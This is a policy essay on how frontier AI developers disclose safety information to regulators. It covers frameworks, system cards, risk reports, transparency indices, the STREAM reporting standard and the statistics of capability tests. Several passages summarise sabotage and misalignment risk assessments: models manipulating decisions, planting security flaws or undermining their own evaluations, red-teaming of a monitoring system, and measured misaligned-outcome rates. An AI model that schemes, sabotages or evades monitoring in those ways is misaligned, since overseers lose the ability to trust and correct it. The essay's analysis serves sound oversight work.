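# Safety disclosures by frontier AI developers: why they tell regulators too little, and what a minimum transparency standard could require

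## What developers publish and what a regulator needs to learn from it

A safety disclosure is an AI developer's account, to the public or to an authority, of the harm its models could do and the steps it takes to guard against that harm. Regulators are most concerned with disclosures from frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability. These companies disclose most of this information in safety frameworks, model reports and, in Anthropic's case, periodic risk reports. All three began as voluntary publications, but laws such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) now require the larger companies to publish some of this material. Officials depend on it because the companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues point out in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment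 study of how California should implement SB 53.

### The three documents

A safety framework is a company's standing policy that names levels of risk and the safeguards each level requires. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, such as filters, monitoring, limits on access and training the model to refuse certain requests. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. The company had revised it eight times by July 2026. Under the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a second oversight body.

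OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the same function and covers three areas of capability, one of them biological and chemical. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting this framework (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A second public document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, explains how OpenAI's practices line up with Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. Anyone checking whether a company follows its framework must therefore first establish which document applies, and which version.

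A model report describes one model's abilities, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards around it. The developer writes the report and publishes it when the model comes out, usually under the name "model card" or "system card". *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card as a record of one or two pages. Researchers had found that systems such as face detectors failed more often for some groups of people than for others, and the paper called for developers to publish test results for each group separately. The proposed card has nine sections, including model details, intended use and caveats, and the paper gives two completed examples, for programs that detect smiles in photographs and toxic comments. It lists policymakers among the intended readers, but it already allowed developers to keep proprietary training techniques out of the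 card.

Meta introduced the system card in February 2022, arguing that products often combine several models and that cards for single models don't show how the whole system behaves. OpenAI later argued similarly that a system's effects depend on use policies, access controls and monitoring as well as on the model. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, sets out both arguments and compares what companies had published. Meta's card for LLaMA listed the sources of its training data with percentages, including 67% from one web collection and 4.5% from GitHub. Its card for Llama 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, hardware, training computation or training method. Google, Meta and OpenAI all cited Mitchell and colleagues as the template for their cards, but readers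 could no longer compare one company's card with another's.

Today's system cards are long, and their main subject has shifted. Mitchell and colleagues asked how well a model works and for whom. Frontier developers now also have to ask whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks, which they test with dangerous-capability evaluations. OpenAI planned to publish a capabilities report and a safeguards report with each launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

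In a periodic risk report, the newest form of disclosure, a company assesses its models together as of a given date and judges how much risk remains after safeguards. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried out the idea in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, released with two reviews, one internal and one by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. The first full report followed in February 2026 and the second, at 186 pages, in August (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Anthropic's policy is to publish a report every three to six months. Company experts draft it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, at least 200 employees see the full text, and the public gets a redacted version.

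Outsiders learned from the August risk report that Anthropic has an unreleased model, "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than the best one it sells, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A model report published only at release would not have covered it. GovAI considers the risk reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rest largely on what the company chooses to report about itself.

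### What a regulator has to decide

Customers, investors, researchers, journalists and officials read these documents for different purposes. Some disclosures are not public, such as the confidential summaries that *SB 53* requires large developers to send California on how they assess catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) borrow the rule from financial reporting that a fact is material if omitting it could reasonably influence a decision the report's main readers have to make. They expect benchmark scores to mean little to policymakers, who they think need to know about a company's main risks, strategy and lines of responsibility. That information is more useful to a legislator than to an official who has to act on a particular model. A regulator of frontier AI may have to make at least three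 decisions, and each depends on different facts.

One thing a regulator needs to learn is whether a developer kept its own rules. California's attorney general can enforce SB 53 with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations*. An official would need the wording of the rule on the relevant day, a record of what the company did and when, and the name of whoever approved it. The wording matters because frameworks contain both commitments and goals. Anthropic describes the targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published plan of safety work, as public goals and expressly not as hard commitments, so missing one would not break a commitment. Whether a company complied can also depend on small details. Anthropic's web page of changes to its policy (2026) lists shortfalls the company found in its own conduct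 in 2024. One round of evaluations finished three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques.

Deciding whether a model needs restrictions is harder, and California is working on it now. On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend further safety measures for the most powerful systems. Anthropic and OpenAI submitted proposals, which the Russian news site iXBT described in *Anthropic and OpenAI Proposed Different Ways to Stop Dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic would let the attorney general ask a court to suspend the release, internal use or further development of a dangerous model, once an independent assessment had confirmed the danger. OpenAI would require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arises. Under either proposal, someone has to establish that a given model is dangerous.

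A regulator first needs to know the threat model, a description of who might cause a harm, by what route, and which of the model's abilities would help. Anthropic's policy contains two for chemical and biological weapons. In one, people with something like an undergraduate science degree get significant help in making a known kind of weapon. In the other, a well-funded team develops a new kind, using the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. A quiz on textbook laboratory methods is relevant to the first threat but barely to the second, so an official can use the score only if they know which threat the testers had in mind.

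The score also depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out the model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. A low score after little effort is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. The elicitation techniques missing from some of Anthropic's 2024 tests were "best-of-N" testing, in which the model makes several attempts and the testers count the best, and "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which they ask it to reason in writing before it answers. Anthropic judged the risk that it had substantially underestimated the model to be low.

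A human baseline is the score of a described group of people on the same test, which lets readers compare the model's performance with theirs. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 showed "human-level performance" on graduate exams. The phrase doesn't specify which people GPT-4 was compared with, how long they had or what they could look up.

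A model's abilities matter less if users cannot reach them, so a regulator also needs to know about the safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic planned four layers: checks on who gets access, classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), slower monitoring afterwards, and a process for finding and fixing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. A regulator needs to know which layers are running, for which users, and how well they have withstood attacks.

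Layers of this sort are designed for customers' use of a model. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before release or without any release. It creates a different kind of exposure, which is the one that matters for an unreleased model. The Chinese outlet ITHome reported in *OpenAI Reveals a Near-Miss With a Runaway Model* that, according to an OpenAI statement of 18 November 2026, the company's staff can give such models access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure.

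To decide whether the law needs changing, legislators need facts about many companies over several years. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend annually whether and how to update the definitions in SB 53, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The law applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. To judge whether these thresholds are still appropriate, the department would have to know whether models below the computing threshold have caught up with those above it, and whether serious incidents happen at companies the law does not cover. One company's disclosures cannot provide this evidence if no other company measures the same thing. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues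 regard gathering such evidence as a central aim of SB 53, because regulating too early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed.

### A test for vagueness

A statement that would suit every outcome is no help with any of these decisions. Three questions bring the defect out:

- Could any observation contradict the statement?
- Could a qualified outsider judge the evidence for it?
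- Could a reader compare it with another developer's statement?

Each of these questions has a precedent. For the first, Stanford HAI advises policymakers to ask what exactly a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. A test can measure accuracy in arithmetic directly, but a claim of "intelligence" needs an argument connecting it to a test score. Anthropic's own policy contains something close to the second question. It calls a risk report "significantly redacted" if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. This is a weak check, because the company's own officers and oversight bodies decide when a report fits that description. For the third, Allison-Hope and Wallace include comparability among the principles they want AI companies to adopt from established corporate reporting.

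In February 2026 Anthropic published a *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6. The report assesses the risk that a model used heavily at AI companies or in government might manipulate decisions or plant security flaws. According to NDTV, Anthropic judged the overall risk to be "very low but not negligible".

On its own, Anthropic's verdict that the risk is "very low" but "not negligible" can't be disproved by any event, because it gives no probability, period or list of outcomes. A disaster would be as consistent with it as a quiet year. The narrower claims that support the verdict are easier to disprove. They include the claims that the model has no coherent dangerous goals and that it can't undermine the tests of its behaviour. Evidence that the model consistently deceived its testers would contradict both. The verdict is therefore informative to the extent that Anthropic explains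 how much it would change if one of those claims proved false.

The result on the second question is mixed. Anthropic laid out its reasoning at length, but in what it called the external-facing version, so outsiders presumably see less than the company's own reviewers did. On the related question of whether Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic conceded that a confident "no" required assessments "more subjective than we would like", which outsiders can read but cannot repeat.

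Readers can compare Anthropic's risk verdicts over time, but not with OpenAI's grades. The 2025 pilot by Bowman and colleagues ended in almost the same words as a later Anthropic verdict. In August 2026, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", so readers can see the direction of change. Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, placed the company's Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This meant that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. That grade describes the model's ability, while Anthropic's verdict describes the risk that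 remains once safeguards are in place, so the two can't be ranked against each other.

Publishing numbers does not solve the problem by itself. Tom's Hardware reported in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that, in one of OpenAI's internal tests of computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol produced misaligned outcomes 18.8% of the time and Astra 3.4%. A second run of the test could contradict these figures, but while the test stays inside OpenAI, outsiders cannot inspect its tasks or run another company's model on them. An invented probability would not have improved Anthropic's sentence about Opus 4.6 either, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calibrate one. A careful company may have nothing better than a judgement, but it can still state which finding would change that judgement.

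### Withheld, unclear or weak

Readers who learn little from a report tend to blame secrecy, and sometimes they are right. The contents list of Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, includes an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]". The company commits to disclosing each redaction and aims to give a brief reason, so readers know that something is missing. Silent omission would be worse because nobody can detect it from the text. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was moderately reassured by the August report, on the presumption that Anthropic had not quietly left out the worst. Clearer writing cannot make up for withheld information, so someone outside the company has to see what was withheld.

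Published information can also be unclear. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published an *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The report described red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers) of the system that monitors the model. Three days later, Anthropic amended the text to clarify that the testers had attacked one key component, not the full system. Readers of the original wording could have thought the full system had been tested. The correction took a few words and required no new experiment or release of secrets.

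A developer can also report clearly on a weak test. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its best task-based evaluations of automated research had saturated, meaning that models now score so close to the top that the results no longer distinguish a moderate ability from a dangerous one. The company kept its rating for this risk at "low", though one security blogger, in a post also called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), thought it did so with noticeably less conviction. Fewer redactions would not help, because the company lacks a harder test. If a regulator punished the company for this admission, other companies would have a reason to leave out similar ones.

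These faults look much alike from outside. NTIA complained that companies' documents differ so widely that readers struggle to distinguish "obfuscation from unknowns". A missing figure may have been withheld, overlooked or never measured. A developer can also write clearly, withhold nothing and still be wrong about its own systems. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, and according to the same blog post it then revised a past rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon. Even an expert could not have learned of the gap from Anthropic's earlier reports.

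## How much the published reports contain

To find out how common these faults are, several research groups have scored many developers or models, each with its own list of questions. The lists cover different things, from the facts a company publishes about its business to whether a safety result exists for a named model. Most of the scores are low, but how low depends a good deal on the list.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

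Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other American universities have scored companies on transparency about their foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. Their index has 100 indicators, each with a definition, notes on what satisfies it and an example of a sufficient disclosure. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 for the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They asked each company to report on its own practices. Seven of the 13 did, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic, from material they found themselves.

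The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in any edition, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The average in 2024 was 58, but the two averages are not directly comparable. The title of Stanford HAI's announcement, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), presents the drop as a change in the industry, which is only partly right.

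The researchers rewrote the indicators, adding new topics and setting stricter requirements for several old ones, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A company could therefore publish exactly what it had published before and lose points. The list of companies also changed. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney entered the index for the first time, with scores of 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49.

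Companies also cooperated less in 2025, when only 30% of those the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. The reports had produced much of the earlier improvement, since companies used them in 2024 to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points, the largest drop of any company. Some of that fall may reflect only the missing report, though a company that stops answering questions has in a sense become less transparent. Some of the rise in the average score from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 may likewise reflect the introduction of company reports, because the first edition used only what companies had already made public.

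Better evidence of a real decline comes from specific facts that companies stopped disclosing. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. Rankings also help, because all companies in a given year are scored on the same indicators. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI held the top two places in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025.

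The total is of limited use to a regulator concerned with catastrophic harm. Thirty-four of the indicators concern what goes into a model, including the sources of its training data and the energy its training consumed. A company can score many points on these without telling officials anything about whether the model could assist with a biological weapon. The findings on evaluations are more relevant. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish results for both capabilities and risks, but often explain little about their methods and give too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Only some companies let outside evaluators test a model before release.

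No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Overlap can raise a model's score by letting it answer from memory. This is a serious problem when a company promotes a high score, but a smaller one when a safety claim depends on a low score. Missing information about elicitation is a bigger problem for such safety claims, because a model would score lower if testers made too little effort to draw out its abilities.

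The index is also out of date. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3 among the models behind its scores. Their makers have since replaced all of them, and in July 2026 the project's website still showed the December 2025 edition as the latest.

### What the safety frameworks promise

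In a study from the same month, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked only at safety frameworks. They scored those of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they gave a score, the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Readers who disagree with a score can therefore find the source of the disagreement, which is hard to do with most ratings.

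Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice among its competitors on every criterion. They called this score the peer ceiling.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
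| Treating risks (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks (decisions, audit, transparency) | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest for governance, which covers who decides, who audits and what outsiders can see. Companies can name a responsible executive or bring in an auditor without a scientific breakthrough, and other industries have done both for decades. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. The peer ceiling is much lower for analysing risk, where the methods are still immature. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate.

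Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks qualify major decisions, including whether to pause development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". A company that says it may consider a pause meets that commitment whether or not it pauses. The researchers concede that this flexibility may be sensible when the technology is so uncertain, but they conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own planning than as a means for outsiders to hold it to account.

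Some promises had also weakened over time, and without a record of what changed and why, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

These percentages measure only whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company follows it. A firm could reach the peer ceiling by copying paragraphs from its competitors. The criteria also keep scores down because they describe practices that nuclear power and aviation had decades to develop. But the median makes the industry look better than it is, because it leaves out companies with no framework. The July 2026 safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, lists four such companies: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai. Anthropic's score is also out of date, because the company has rewritten its framework since it was scored.

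### Grades for dangerous-capability testing

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) tries to grade what companies do, not just their written promises. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then each gave letter grades, on the American scale, in the areas they knew best.

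Six of the indicators concern risk assessment. They cover dangerous-capability evaluations, how openly a company describes its elicitation, controlled trials with human subjects, independent review of the company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and payments to people who find flaws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ in this area, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

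The three leaders documented how they tested their models. For example, they ran evaluations on "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Google DeepMind's model cards gave less detail than the other two companies' reports. Meta had expanded its testing but left out evaluations of manipulation. One reviewer saw "gaping holes" at xAI, including the lack of any data on whether its models could automate AI research.

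The reviewers also found gaps that the leading companies shared. No company had run a human uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help, on the flagship model that the institute assessed. Such a trial is close to a direct test of Anthropic's threat model for people with only basic scientific training. Without one, officials have to infer how much the model helps people from its score when it works alone. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations. One reviewer complained that companies define dangerous capabilities narrowly and never explain how they chose which risks to test.

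A letter grade hides most of this detail. Reviewers could weight the indicators within an area as they liked. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot work out which gap lowered a company's grade. The report also gives OpenAI two overall grades for the same score of 2.28, a C in its table and a C+ in its text. Some indicators measure something other than disclosure or testing. One in the information sharing area records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which is a political position.

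An F in risk assessment is especially hard to interpret. The institute says that the lowest-scoring companies offered little of substance to assess, and that it struggles to separate poor transparency from poor practice. A company that tests thoroughly in private would look the same as one that doesn't test at all.

A company can also rise on one index while falling on another. Meta's score on the transparency index halved between 2024 and 2025, largely because of what it published about Llama 4. On the Future of Life Institute's index, it rose from sixth place to fourth between the winter of 2025 and the summer of 2026, and received credit for a more detailed safety framework. Both results can be right, but an official would be wrong to treat either as a measure of Meta's overall openness.

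### The count of Chinese releases

The simplest and most recent measurement comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, which reported in October 2026 how many Chinese models had any published safety result. According to The Indian Express, the firm reviewed 857 models that nine leading developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a safety result that it could match to a specific model for 31 of them, or 3.6%. The result was available at or before launch for only nine models, or 1.1%, and came after launch for the other 22.

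The firm's researchers searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a figure or a substantive finding on matters such as harmful output, privacy, resistance to jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). They did not count general statements that a company had trained a model to be safe or had evaluated it. DeepSeek, for instance, says in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but a reader cannot connect that statement to a result for any one model. But a single figure for toxic language was enough for a model to count, even if its developer had published nothing about weapons or cyberattacks.

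The 3.6% depends heavily on what the firm counted as a release. It counted each size and version of a model separately and did not extend a flagship's result to its variants. If a developer tests its largest model, publishes the result and releases nine smaller versions alongside it, this method gives a disclosure rate of 10%. The total also includes 116 research models and goes back to 2021, before any company had published a safety framework. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the nine companies by their percentages, because the companies name and divide up their models differently.

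The figure also doesn't show that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones, because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable number for the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published reports for some of their major launches, but a fair comparison would have to include every small or specialised version they released over the same five years.

The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model together with public results of dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding doesn't depend on the number of variants, and it is more informative for a regulator than the 3.6% because it concerns the most capable models and the gravest risks.

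This finding covers only what companies published, and the firm stressed that they may have run tests in private. There is also evidence of testing whose results outsiders can't use. CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, released evaluations of 15 models from three companies in July 2025. Its tests on Chinese models have identified high risks, but it has published most of the results without naming the model, according to the newsletter ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. An official reading them would learn that some model has a serious weakness, but not which one to restrict.

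### Length, accuracy and usefulness

Page counts are a rougher guide than any of these scores. Mitchell and colleagues proposed a model card of one or two pages, while Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has 186, partly because it covers more than one model. But a report can also grow because the developer has added benchmarks without explaining any of them more fully. Under SemiAnalysis's rule, a hundred pages about a company's approach to safety would not count if they contained no finding about a named model, while one line in a launch note giving the jailbreak success rate would count in full. A detail that changes how an official reads a result can be as short as Anthropic's correction about the testing of its monitoring system.

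Better questions would improve these indices, but readers still wouldn't know whether the answers are true. The scorers work mainly from what companies say about themselves. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A scorer who gave Anthropic credit for its classifier during the eleven months when the gap went unnoticed would have followed the rules but been wrong about the safeguard.

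Companies can also score higher by putting more effort into the scoring process. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports and discussed them more with the researchers scored considerably higher. Some of those companies may be more open, but a company can learn what earns points and supply it. A regulator that set a target score would encourage companies to do this.

Even a true and complete answer may be of little use. If one developer publishes a result from a saturated test and another publishes a result from a harder test, SemiAnalysis's method would count each as one disclosure, but only the second result would help an official decide whether to restrict a model.

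## How a dangerous-capability test is reported

Officials need to know how a developer obtained a score before they can use it. Many model reports include results from the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its questions describe problems with laboratory procedures, and the model has to work out what went wrong. If laboratory technique is a major barrier for novices who want to make a biological weapon, a model that does well on the test could help them overcome it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published results on some version of the test in the spring of 2025, and Anthropic was still using it in September 2026.

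### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what a developer should disclose about a dangerous-capability test. STREAM stands for "Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". The first version, from August 2025, covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Three of the researchers each drafted a list, building on an earlier checklist by Luca Righetti of GovAI, and then merged their drafts. They revised the result after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people also used a late version to score two model reports, to check whether their scores would be consistent.

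The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What the developer has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model, the scores that would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, the origin of the answer key, and who or what graded the answers |
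| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards active during the test, and how testers drew out its best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people scored on the same test, or why the developer made no such comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would have changed it, expected future performance, the time allowed for review, and any notable disagreement |

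Some criteria apply only when people grade the answers, and others only when a model does. Which baseline criteria apply also depends on whether the developer compared the tested model with people. At most 23 criteria therefore apply to a test with one kind of grader and one kind of baseline.

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a further requirement for full credit. A report gets half a point for meeting the minimum, one point for meeting both, and nothing otherwise. For a human baseline, for example, the minimum is giving the number of people and their qualifications, and full credit also requires explaining how the developer recruited them. The information has to be in the model report itself, so a developer that uses a published benchmark must repeat the human scores from the original paper. A developer may leave out dangerous details without losing credit if an independent body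 has seen them and provides a statement about them.

STREAM grades only how well a test is reported, so a developer could earn full marks for a badly designed test if the report let readers see that the design was bad. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. This narrow scope has an advantage, because testing methods change quickly and a standard that prescribed particular tests would soon be out of date. The US government is working separately on test quality. In February 2026 NIST (2026), the federal standards agency, reported that its AI centre had released draft best practices for automated benchmark evaluations for public comment.

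### Three reports from the spring of 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because few others were as detailed. All three came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have been following it. For most of the tests, two of the three analysts graded the reporting independently, then settled disagreements with the third. They also sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams for comment.

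Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any. These totals combine the best reporting on any test by any company, and the reporting on individual tests was much less complete. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

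Each company could easily have closed some of the gaps in its report by copying what a competitor had already done. On the virology test, Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but not the scores of human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but no labelled intervals.

The seven unmet criteria included providing a sample question, describing elicitation in full, and specifying what results would have led to a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may have left out questions because they feared helping attackers, or because published questions can end up in later models' training data. Companies could still provide a sample despite these concerns, since OpenAI had published a partly redacted question in 2024, and releasing one question puts far less of a test at risk than releasing all of them.

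The study covers only three reports, and its three authors had all helped write STREAM. They concede that reasonable people could grade some items differently. The three models are also several generations old, so the totals describe reporting in early 2025, not any company's current practice. The examples are still useful because they show how a missing detail can change the meaning of a score.

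### The questions and the form of the answers

The report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions", which Anthropic said covered biological weapons and specific steps in making them. As Reed and colleagues point out, readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, or whether a good answer was a summary or detailed technical instructions. A model that can plan the work is a more serious concern than one that can only recall facts, which may add little to what people can find in a library. A single redacted example would have helped readers tell which of these abilities the test measured.

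Readers also need to know how many questions the model answered and, if the developer used only part of a longer test, how it chose that part. If the developer kept only the hardest questions, the model would score lower and look less dangerous than it is.

The format of the answers can matter as much as the content of the questions. If a question has five options and exactly one is correct, a blind guess succeeds 20% of the time. If one or more may be correct, and the model must choose all the correct ones and no others, there are 31 possible answers and a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time. The single-answer format also helps a model with partial knowledge, which can eliminate the options that look wrong and choose what is left.

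OpenAI used a single-answer version of the virology test for o3. The new model scored 59%, exactly the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later tested both models on the version it recommends, in which they had to find every correct option:

| Version of the virology test | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| All correct answers | 35% | 44% |

An official reading OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in a virology laboratory. But on a harder version of the test, o3 answered about a quarter more questions correctly than o1. Reed and colleagues think the easier version may have been saturated at around 59%, in which case the two models could tie even though one was more capable.

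The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because OpenAI used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, and SecureBio ran the later tests itself. OpenAI disclosed that it had used the single-answer version, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out. But OpenAI did not warn readers that the format might hide differences between models. It had given a clear explanation of this kind for another test in the same report, where it replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones.

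### Who marked the answers

Grading a multiple-choice test takes only an answer key, but the key can be wrong. If it is, the model loses points for correct answers and appears less capable than it is. STREAM therefore requires developers to disclose who wrote the key and whether anyone checked it. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample answer, two microbiologists write the marking scheme, two others check it independently, and the team discards five questions they disagree on.

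Open-ended answers require more judgement. When people grade them, readers need to know the graders' expertise, how many of them marked each answer, and whether they knew which answers came from a model. They also need to know how often the graders agreed, preferably as a statistic that allows for agreement by chance. One such statistic is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

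Suppose two graders each mark 80% of the answers as correct and agree on 90% of them. If they marked at random at the same rates, they would still agree on 68%, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reporting only the 90% makes the grading look more reliable than it is.

Developers often use a language model as the grader because experts are slow and expensive. Automated graders have faults, such as a tendency to favour answers from models of their own family. A developer can check for this by having experts mark a sample of the same answers. In another of STREAM's examples, three microbiologists grade 192 of 1,920 answers, and their marks correlate with the automated ones at about 0.8. STREAM doesn't require such a check, but the developer has to disclose whether it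 made one. If it didn't, it must explain why to get full credit.

### How far a score could be from the truth

A test contains only a sample of the questions that someone could ask about a subject. With a different sample of equal difficulty, the same model would probably get a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this effect could be. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the model's true success rate. For a test on which each answer is right or wrong, a common approximation is:

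p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. The private test in the Claude Opus 4 report had 33 questions. If a hypothetical model got 20 of them right, its score would be 61%, and the formula would give 0.606 ± 0.167, or roughly 44% to 77%.

Suppose the developer had decided in advance that any score below 70% would rule out a dangerous ability. A score of 61% is below that threshold, but the interval extends to 77%, so the model's true success rate could easily be above 70%. The whole interval would fall below 70% only if the model got no more than 17 questions right.

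If the threshold were 50%, the model would appear to have crossed it, but it might have done so by luck because the interval starts at 44%. It would need at least 22 correct answers for the whole interval to be above 50%. Its 20 correct answers can't show that it is below 70% or that it is above 50%.

The right response depends on who bears the burden of proof. A cautious rule would compare the threshold with the top of the interval, so a model with this result would count as safe only if a score of 77% were acceptable. This rule would sometimes impose safeguards on models that don't need them. It would also give developers a reason to write longer tests, because quadrupling the number of questions halves the width of the interval. With 80 correct answers out of 132, the score is still 61%, but the interval shrinks to between 52% and 69% and excludes both thresholds.

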